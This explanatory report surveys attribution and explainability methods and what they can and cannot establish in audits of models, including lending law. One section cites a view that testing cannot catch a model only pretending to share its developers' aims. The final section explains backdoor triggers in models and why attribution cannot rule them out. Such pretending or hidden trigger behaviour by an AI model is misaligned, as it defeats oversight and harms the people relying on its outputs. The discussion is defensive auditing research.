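| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 0.36 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.71 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.57 | 0.96 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| LRP (gamma rule) | 0.64 | 0.87 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.64 | 0.86 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| New method | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

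The new method put the largest share of its attribution inside the object's outline. On the only measure of faithfulness, where lower is better, it did worse than SmoothGrad, a 2017 method. With settings chosen for faithfulness, it scored 6.78, still worse than both forms of LRP. The version that reproduces LRP scored 0.51 for location and 6.97 for faithfulness, so the changes that moved the highlights onto the object also made the map less accurate about what the network used.

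KernelSHAP led in the pointing game partly because of how hits were counted. It gives every pixel in a large patch the same score, and the researchers counted a hit if any pixel in the top patch touched the object. When they instead picked one pixel from the patch at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

The total improvement in faithfulness in this table between 2013 and 2024 is the fall from the plain gradient's 8.08 to AttnLRP's 6.43. SmoothGrad had achieved almost two thirds of that improvement by 2017. AttnLRP's clearer advantage over SmoothGrad is that it is 11 times faster.

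Researchers do not seem to have a long-run measure of faithfulness like the records of chip performance. The scores in these two papers can't be combined, because the papers tested different networks, removed different things and used different scales. To measure a trend, researchers would have to run each year's methods on the same networks, preferably ones with planted shortcuts, so that a change in the test could not raise the scores. Until then, we can say how many fewer runs an attribution needs than in 2018, but not how much more faithful it is.

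## Do reliable attributions need a different kind of model, or a look inside it?

Faster methods still have the same problem as earlier masking methods, because a trained network has usually never learned to handle missing inputs. One response is to train networks to handle them. Another is to look inside the network and attribute its output to internal parts as well as to the input.

### Teaching a network what "absent" means

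Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, worked with RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. Such models usually see only about 15% of tokens masked in training, while a deletion test masks anything up to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on one task) contains no masks at all, so the model may also forget what the mask token means. The researchers' remedy, masked fine-tuning, changes only the training examples:

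1. Leave half the texts in each batch intact, so the network learns the task as usual.
2. For each of the other texts, pick a masking rate at random between 0 and 100%, and mask that share of its tokens.
3. Train the network to give the right label for both halves.

A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a network that handles masks properly should do at least as well on it as always guessing the most common label would. Only the networks with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that. In a statistical test of the networks' internal signals, masked texts consistently resembled the training data only after masked fine-tuning. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on intact texts in the 16 datasets, but training took up to about twice as long, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks.

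Madsen and colleagues could then run a deletion test without retraining. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, recomputed the attribution, masked more, and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall from random masking. A score of 0 means the attribution did no better than random masking, and 100 means accuracy dropped immediately to its level on fully masked text.

| Method | Film reviews | Questions about short stories |
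|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −12 | 66 |
| Gradient (length) | 40 | 96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 106 | 136 |
| Leave-one-out | 171 | 136 |
| Search for the best masking order | 187 | 139 |

Test scores can exceed 100 because a method with signed scores can mask the words that support the right label and keep those that count against it, which pushes the network towards the wrong answer. The search in the last row optimises the test score directly, so its lead isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. The table also doesn't show that masked fine-tuning made any method more faithful, because that would require the same test on an ordinary network, where the researchers consider it invalid.

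Training with masks can also change which inputs a network uses. For the lender with two identical income columns, an ordinary network may use only the employer's figure. If training often masks that column, the network does better by learning to use the tax figure whenever the employer's is missing. Masking either column alone then changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. These scores clearly show the effect of removing one column, but someone could still misread them as meaning that the network ignores income. Recomputing the scores after each round of masking helps, because once one column is masked, the other gets a high score.

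### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs trained a language model on masked text from start to finish, whereas most large language models learn from text without gaps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues presented the model, Steerling-8B, in August and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). (Andreas Madsen is the first author of both papers.) Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to restore tokens masked at random. To write, it starts with a block of 64 mask tokens and fills them in.

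The Guide Labs team calls an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Validity means that training covered the kind of change used to define the scores, such as replacing a token with a mask. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of such a change to within a chosen tolerance *ξ*:

|observed change in output − predicted change| ≤ *ξ*

A network can satisfy the first condition but fail the second. Take *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ with both inputs at 1, and suppose the network has been trained to treat 0 as "absent". Integrated Gradients gives each input ½, but masking either one lowers the output by 1. Each attribution therefore underestimates the effect of masking by ½, even if the network correctly treats masked inputs as absent.

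Steerling-8B's input attributions use Integrated Gradients with the mask token's vector as the baseline. This is better justified than using a vector of zeros, which never appeared in training. The team also says that the path from the mask to the actual token runs through states the model was trained on, but this is true only of the two endpoints. During training, each position holds either a mask or a word, never a vector between them.

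The paper's four measures of interpretability don't show whether the input attributions are faithful. They all concern the concept module, and none compares an input token's attribution score with the effect of masking that token. The concept module sits just before the output and splits each output token's score into an exact sum of contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, roughly three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person could interpret.

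Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are close to those of some older models of similar size and well below those of others:

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction tuning, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

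On average, the base model scored 6 points lower than the others, and the instruction-tuned version 12 points lower. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so interpretability is not the only possible reason for the gap. LLaDA also learns by restoring masked tokens, and it did about as well as Llama 3, which suggests that masking need not lower scores much.

For a cleaner comparison, the team trained smaller models on the same data with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module made performance slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. This experiment did not isolate the effect of training with masks, which input attribution depends on. Too much masking clearly hurt performance. As the schedule moved towards masking 80% of tokens, the model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a test of general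 knowledge. In a later trial, the model reached 41.6% on MMLU when masking rates were spread evenly and 28.0% when they stayed around 80%.

Guide Labs builds and promotes models of this kind and offers Steerling-8B through its product Clarity, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than its own. The approach also can't explain a model already in use, because retraining it with masks would produce a different model.

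### Attributing an output to internal features

Researchers can examine what a finished model does between input and output. Suppose an input attribution shows that a lender's network relied on an applicant's postcode when it refused a loan. The network may have used the postcode as a sign of house prices or of race, and the postcode's attribution score is the same either way. If researchers could find the network's internal signals for house prices and race, they could attribute the refusal to one or the other.

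Single neurons are poor candidates for such signals because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's signals as a sum:

signals ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called an internal feature, and each *a* is its strength for the current token. Training rewards an accurate sum in which only a few features from a large dictionary have nonzero strength. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) that these texts show when a feature is active but not what effect it has.

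An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features connect a prompt to an output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active in each layer and the output, and each arrow is scored by how much one node contributed to the next. Researchers often compute the graph on a replacement model, in which readable features stand in for some of the original layers, so the graph can be wrong wherever the two models work differently.

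### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September a method that learns which internal parts matter for a task. The parts can be attention heads, neurons, sparse-autoencoder features or the connections between components. The method needs pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "12 + 5 =" and "12 + 7 =". Every part starts with a score of 0, and training repeats these steps:

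1. Pick a random budget *k*, the number of parts to keep.
2. Turn each score *s* into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, *σ*(*s* + *c*), choosing *c* so that the weights add up to *k*.
3. Run the first prompt, but blend each part's signal with its signal from the second prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the original signal and a weight of 0 replaces it.
4. Adjust the scores so that the network favours the first prompt's answer (17) more strongly over the second's (19).

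With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1.5 gives weights of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, and a budget of 1 gives 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A larger budget raises every weight without changing the order, so each selection fits inside the next larger one, like the dolls the method is named after. The result is one ranking for a whole task, which describes global importance and doesn't explain any single output.

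Arora and colleagues prove that the first adjustment this training makes to the scores is a form of an older method, gradient times input. Averaged over budgets, that adjustment is a form of Integrated Gradients, another older method. Matryoshka attribution keeps adjusting the scores, so it can correct mistakes that a single gradient step leaves in place.

The researchers also argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, but their method produces a ranking, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The method also optimises directly for the question of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. Even if the theorem doesn't apply, the ranking could still be wrong, so it has to be tested by experiment.

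On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method scored 5.6 on a hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts of a network, replaces the rest and measures how strongly the network still favours the original answer. A score of 1 means that it favours that answer exactly as strongly as the intact network does. At 5.6, the selected parts favoured the answer several times as strongly, presumably because the selection left out parts that suppress it. The method is therefore very useful for finding parts that promote an answer, but the parts it selects don't faithfully reproduce the network's behaviour.

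The method also trained on the quantity the benchmark scores, as Ra-NEM did with insertion curves. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit. They added a second measure, which counts how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small selections. The method did well on that too.

### SHAP on 116 internal features

In October, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP can identify which internal features affect a model. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers. The test had three stages:

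1. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal features and predicts whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.
2. Use SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.
3. Strengthen one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measure how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moves.

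Across the 116 features that were active often enough and that the linear probe used, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect on GPT-2 was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. The sign of the score did not predict whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful" (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero). On the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Several methods can therefore agree on a ranking that is only weakly correlated with the effects.

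These figures are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look. The scores explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2, which may not use the features as the probe does. The way the researchers averaged the scores also explains much of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's overall score is

weight × (average strength in the test reviews − average strength in 100 background reviews).

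Both groups of reviews are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely random. The lender's contributions averaged to zero over all applicants for the same reason. The linear probe's raw weights, which this averaging does not affect, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

Scores for single reviews avoid the problem. They predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, but still poorly. Among the features active in a review, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes.

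The researchers also made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature changed by the edit above a randomly chosen feature 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because they read the features at the last token and always added the new clause at the end. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern with watermarks in images.

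### How far internal methods can be trusted

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues classify input attribution separately from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. They argue that training and testing a model's behaviour do not robustly guard against failures such as a model only pretending to share its developers' aims. But they are also unsure whether current internal methods are suitable or sufficient for addressing such failures.

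Their list of problems with sparse autoencoders includes features that never activate, duplicate features, single ideas split across several features, and dictionaries that change with the random numbers used to start training. The Guide Labs team, which has an interest in the alternative, cites a 2026 study in which autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on some standard tests. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can lead to false confidence.

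An incomplete or mislabelled dictionary of features is a particular danger when an auditor wants to show that a network doesn't use something. If no feature labelled "race" is active when the lender's network refuses an applicant, the network may not be using race. But the dictionary may also have no such feature or have split it into several, or someone may have mislabelled it. An active feature is easier to check, because the auditor can switch it off, run the network again and see whether the refusal changes.

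## Can outsiders rely on explanations supplied by the company being audited?

An auditor needs access to the network's internals to switch off a feature inside it. A rejected loan applicant usually gets only the decision and whatever the lender says about it. The lender chooses the explanation method, runs it and reports the result, and may have reasons to prefer one result over another.

### What the law requires

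Several laws entitle people to reasons for some automated decisions. The three below are among the most relevant to credit, and none requires attribution scores.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific, principal reasons, at least on request. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Official commentary from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, doesn't prescribe one method for finding the reasons behind a credit score. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed.

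These can give different answers. Suppose the earlier lender, which approves anyone with at least 600 points, gets an applicant who scores 572. Suppose also that, on average, applicants who just pass earn $60,000, have one missed payment and have lived at their address for three years.

| Feature | This applicant | Points relative to all applicants | Points relative to those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
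| Income ($ thousands) | 45 | −10 | −30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| Years at address | 3 | −20 | 0 |

Both columns show contributions, but they are measured from different baselines. The lender could truthfully give either years at address or income as its main reason. The missed payment doesn't stand out in either column, although without it the applicant would have scored 602 and received the loan.

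In May 2022 the CFPB announced that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even if they relied on complex algorithms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a law firm's summary, this applied even to models so opaque that the lender could not identify the reasons. A second CFPB circular, from September 2023, told lenders not to tick reasons on the agency's sample form if those reasons were inaccurate. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons.

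In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues wrote in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what this requires. The court partly did so in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), which began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the person could ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must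 show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

For the applicant with 572 points, such an explanation might be that an income of $59,000 would have been enough. The lender can find this by running the model again, without any attribution method.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*) adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision to ask the organisation that made it what part a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness.

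Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for the systems it covers to December 2, 2027, but Article 86 is not on the list of postponed provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) likewise shows no change to the Act's general start date.

The right may still be hard to use for now, because the postponed provisions include those that define which systems are high-risk. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those provisions take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the exemption means a bank could keep its present model without ever having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR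 may still require one.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. Developers who use attributions to debug their own model want the most accurate explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest.

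Witnesses in court have interests too, but we can at least ask whether their account is true. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many summaries that are all defensible. The bank can therefore pick the one that suits it without saying anything false. They tested how much room this leaves:

- Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same prediction of one person's income. Two of them were versions of SHAP.
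- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- In a toy example with two groups of people, computing SHAP scores against one group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.
- For a credit model with 20 features, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, which are statements such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned $14,000 more".

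Other researchers have shown that a model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that when a company's interests conflict with those of the people relying on its explanations, the explanations are at best useless and at worst persuade people that an unjustified decision was objective. An auditor who can query the model doesn't need the explanations, because the auditor can test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for two groups in data the auditor chooses.

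Part of this argument assumes that the bank makes the choices. If a regulator fixed the method, its settings and the baseline in advance, the bank could not choose them. For instance, Regulation B could name one comparison group instead of accepting two. The difference between the linear regression and the random forest is also less troubling than the rest, because an applicant wants to know about the model the bank uses. That difference matters mainly if the bank chose its model for the sake of the explanations.

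Another advantage of counterfactual explanations is that an auditor can check whether one is true with a single query. If the lender says that an income of $59,000 would have been enough, the auditor can submit the same application with that income. But this only verifies the explanation the lender chose to give, and the applicant with one missed payment might have preferred an explanation about the missed payment.

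The claim that explanations are redundant holds for auditors but not for applicants, who usually can't query the model. It also isn't an argument against attribution in general, because Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's own tests may resemble explanation methods. They want the auditor to design and run those tests.

### How many cases it takes to check an explanation

Customers could also pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases this would take. In their analysis, the auditor sees a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, but cannot choose any inputs.

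An explanation here consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions throughout that region. A lender might say, "We refuse people who earn $40,000 to $50,000 and have missed a payment." The auditor looks for other applicants in that region and counts how often the rule is wrong. The lender in the earlier example would approve someone who earns $50,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for eight years, so the rule has exceptions.

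The number of cases depends mainly on *λ*, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region any explanation uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an auditor can succeed with a number of cases on the order of

1/*ε*₂² + 1/(*λγ*²*ε*₁²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here *γ* is the error rate at which a rule counts as bad, *ε*₁ is the leeway the auditor allows around that rate, and *ε*₂ is the margin of error for the share of bad explanations. They also proved that no auditor can do much better in general. With far fewer than 1/*λ* cases, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

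If a region covers 1% of applicants, a pool of 10,000 cases will contain about 100 from that region. If it covers one applicant in a million, the same pool has about a 1% chance of containing one.

Regions can easily be that small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If a linear rule covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

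These data are artificial, and real tables may allow larger regions. Anchors is a method that gives its region as a range for each feature, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think customers could audit it on tables with few columns. They expect saliency maps to be far too local, since a map drawn for one photograph would hardly predict how the model classifies another. Their analysis leaves out Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule.

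An auditor who can choose the inputs can check an explanation much more easily. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 random inputs from the region a rule covers are enough to measure its error rate there to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time, however small the region is. The explanation must state which region it covers, and the auditor needs a way to generate realistic inputs within it. Even then, a rule that predicts every decision correctly can be misleading, because it may refer to income when the model actually used postcode.

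### Checking answers against what the auditor already knows

A company may also answer an auditor's queries differently from a customer's. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for fairness audits, which compare how often two groups get a favourable answer. It didn't test explanations, but an auditor who checks explanations by querying a model faces the same difficulty.

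The auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers. If the company's answers to these cases contain more errors than a model's unaltered answers should, the auditor suspects tampering. The set has to be secret because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both honest and fair.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee that an auditor will catch manipulation. If the correct answers are equally favourable to both groups, a company that changes its biased model's answers as little as possible to make them look fair also moves them closer to the correct ones, so the auditor sees nothing suspicious.

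In experiments on US census records and photographs of celebrities, altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor up to 5,000 cases and set the error limit according to the most accurate model they had trained. In one of four set-ups, recognising whether a person was smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three, a company could still hide some of the gap. Smiles are easy to recognise, so models make few genuine mistakes and the extra ones from altered answers stand out. On harder tasks, altered answers can pass for ordinary errors.

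Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assumed that the company receives all the queries at once and knows that they come from an auditor. An auditor who spreads queries out and disguises them as ordinary applications might do better. A company can also change its model after the audit, which no single round of queries can detect.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Companies often refuse to disclose a model because it is valuable. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, responded to Bordt and colleagues with a system that lets a customer verify how a company computed an explanation without seeing the model's weights. It works like this:

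1. Before any customer applies, the company publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company cannot later claim that it came from a different set.
2. The customer sends an application and a random number. The company combines this number with one it committed to earlier, and the result determines the random inputs that LIME will use. Neither side can choose them.
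3. The company returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that shows that the company followed the agreed procedure with the committed weights, without revealing anything else about them.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof.

Proving a calculation takes much longer than doing it, so Yadav and colleagues looked for shortcuts. For instance, LIME has to search for the regression weights with the smallest total penalty, but the proof doesn't repeat the search. Every regression of this kind has a companion problem, called its dual, whose value can never exceed that smallest penalty. If the penalty of the company's solution is only slightly above a value from the dual, it must be close to the smallest possible.

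They also tried a variant called BorderLIME. Around an applicant who was nowhere near approval, all of LIME's random inputs may lead to refusal, which leaves nothing to explain. BorderLIME first searches for a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. These are average costs for small neural networks:

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
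| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of ordinary LIME took about a minute and a half. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refused applicants would take about eight days on the researchers' 64-processor server, which would be practical for a lender. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, with fewer than 1,000 weights, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each proof has to cover the model's output for 300 random inputs, so proving time would rise steeply for a larger model. We can infer little from these times about a language model with billions of weights.

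A valid proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly on the model it committed to, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. For example, LIME can give both scanner marks on the earlier X-ray a score near zero, and a proof that it computed those scores correctly would still be valid.

The company can also commit to LIME's settings, which stops it from changing them between customers. It could still pick favourable settings at the start, so Bordt and colleagues' objection still applies unless someone else sets them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not protect against a model whose owner trained it to produce innocent-looking explanations. Such protection would require a proof of how the company trained the model, and other researchers have studied such proofs.

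### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for a sample of cases | Look for contradictions between them | Whether explanations with small regions are accurate |
| Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Mask features, test counterfactual explanations, compare groups | Whether customers get the same answers |
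| Weights | Also compute gradients and examine internal features | Whether the company really uses these weights |
| Training data and code | Look for shortcuts, choose realistic baselines, retrain the model | Whether this model uses a shortcut found in the data |

Weights are more useful to an auditor than gradients, because the auditor can use them to run any number of tests without the company seeing the queries and tailoring its answers. The company could still hand over a different model from the one it uses. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the weights would help, because the auditor could check that the weights match it, and customers could check that their decisions came from the same weights.

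Training data matter because many attribution methods need a baseline drawn from data, such as the average applicant. A company that supplies the baseline also influences the scores.

Bordt and colleagues point out that an auditor with full access to the code and data can retrain the model with other settings and compare the results, but would still find it hard to argue that the company's settings were inappropriate. Such tests also take expertise and computing power that an auditor may lack.

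Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of customers can't verify explanations of complex models, and that only an auditor with more access could. Under the EU's amended AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now order the companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

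## Which audit claims can be checked now, and which may become checkable?

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how outsiders could verify what developers say about their AI systems. They expected interpretability, the study of how and why a model produces its outputs, to become a key part of audits wherever AI could harm people's rights or welfare. They thought some uses of AI would depend on whether auditors could understand the model adequately. They described attribution for vision models as arguably one of the best-developed areas of interpretability, but warned that misleading explanations could create "unjustified trust".

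When researchers planted faults in models, saliency maps often failed to reveal them, and people who saw the maps hesitated to reject the faulty models. Auditing itself has grown. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had founded AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for independent safety audits of the top AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and his colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Their eight design principles cover matters such as access, independence and continuous monitoring, but not explanation methods.

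The 2020 report defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence can make more or less likely. Many claims about what a model relies on are too vague to meet this definition until someone specifies what evidence would count against them.

### "This lender's model does not use race"

The claim that a model does not rely on race could mean that it ignores the race field in an application, that it ignores information about race in the other fields, or that it approves racial groups at equal rates.

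To test whether the model ignores the race entry, an auditor can change only that entry and run the model again. This takes one extra run for each alternative entry, and needs neither a baseline nor an attribution method. If the auditor tests 10,000 random applications and no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that changing the entry would change the decision in fewer than 0.03% of such applications. For a language model that reads letters from applicants, the auditor can change a name or a sentence that suggests race, but nobody has a complete list of such hints.

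The test doesn't show whether a feature is a proxy. Suppose a lender has no column for race but adds 40 points for living in the north of a town, where 90% of one racial group and 10% of another live. The rule gives the first group 36 points on average and the second group 4. As with the postcode in the earlier example, an attribution can't show whether the district stands in for race or for something else. Before anyone can test for proxies, someone has to decide which uses of the district are legitimate, which is a legal and moral question.

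Changing only the race entry also assumes that everything else about the applicant, including income and address, would stay the same, which is implausible in a segregated town.

The claim that a classifier approves two groups at equal rates is easier to check. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently to varying degrees. They trained other networks to estimate the gap between the groups, on a 0-to-1 scale, using 4 to 100 queries. Access to a classifier's internal layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the estimating network was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information.

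With 2,000 applicants from each racial group, an auditor can measure a gap in approval rates to within about 3 percentage points, provided somebody has recorded the applicants' race. But the auditor can't tell from the gap whether the model uses race, because a lender could use race to equalise the rates, and a model that ignores race and its proxies could still produce unequal rates.

### "This classifier relies on disease, not on scanner marks"

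An auditor can paint over a scanner mark on an X-ray and still have a realistic image to give the network. The auditor can also copy marks from sick patients' X-rays onto healthy ones, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers. Saliency maps can help the auditor choose which marks to try. Brundage and colleagues describe a map showing that a classifier recognised a wolf by the snow behind it, which suggests that the classifier will misclassify other photographs with snow. An auditor can test that prediction by putting other animals on snow.

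Showing that the network relies on the disease is harder, because there is no simple way to produce an image of the same lungs without pneumonia. A second network could generate such an image, but it might also change other things. A map that highlights the lungs is not enough evidence either, because the network may be responding to a tube that doctors inserted to treat the disease, or to the contrast of the whole image.

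The auditor also can't list shortcuts that nobody has thought of, though research on hidden triggers may help. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a US intelligence research programme on triggers that attackers hide in models. Researchers in the programme found that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves, for instance by always associating cows with grass, and that some of the methods for finding planted triggers can help find these accidental weaknesses.

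For now, an auditor could verify only a narrower claim, such as "adding or removing any of these twelve marks changes fewer than 1% of diagnoses at these three hospitals".

### "This answer rests on the document it cites"

Input attribution is best suited to checking the claim that an answer is based on a particular document in the prompt, because the claim concerns one output and a named part of the input. The document's absence is also fairly easy to define, since a prompt with one document fewer is still an ordinary prompt. The auditor has to read the document to see whether it supports the answer, then run the model again without it to see whether it influenced the answer.

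Deleting the document is not always enough. Suppose a model says that the usual dose of a drug is 20 mg and cites a leaflet. If it gives the same answer without the leaflet, it may have learned the dose in training, but it may still have read the leaflet when it was there. The auditor can learn more by also changing the leaflet to say 30 mg:

| Answer without the leaflet | Answer when the leaflet says 30 mg | Likely explanation |
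|---|---|---|
| No dose | 30 mg | The model took the dose from the leaflet |
| 20 mg | 30 mg | The model had another source but followed the leaflet |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | The model relied on another source |
| No dose | 20 mg | The leaflet reminded the model of a dose it already knew |

If another document in the prompt gives the same dose, editing only one creates a contradiction, so the auditor has to change both. If the model reasons before it answers, it has to write new reasoning for each run, but a few runs are usually enough to check one answer. To estimate how often a system's answers depend on the documents it cites, an auditor could test about 740 randomly chosen answers, for a margin of error of at most five percentage points.

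### "This model has no hidden trigger"

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, is a pattern that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. To prove that a model has none, an auditor would have to rule out misbehaviour on every possible input.

An attribution for one input can't rule out that a model responds to a hidden trigger phrase. Suppose two models give the same output for every text that lacks a certain phrase, but one of them approves any loan application that contains it. An auditor takes an application without the phrase, masks its words in many combinations and runs both models. None of the masked versions contains the phrase, so the two models' outputs are identical, and so are the leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values calculated from them. The gradients are identical too if the models also behave the same on all inputs very close to the ones tested.

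A planted fault can leave traces in a network's maps, but Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 models with the same fault to train a detector. Attribution is much more useful once someone has an input that triggers the fault, because it can show which words are responsible.

Trying every trigger isn't practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years.

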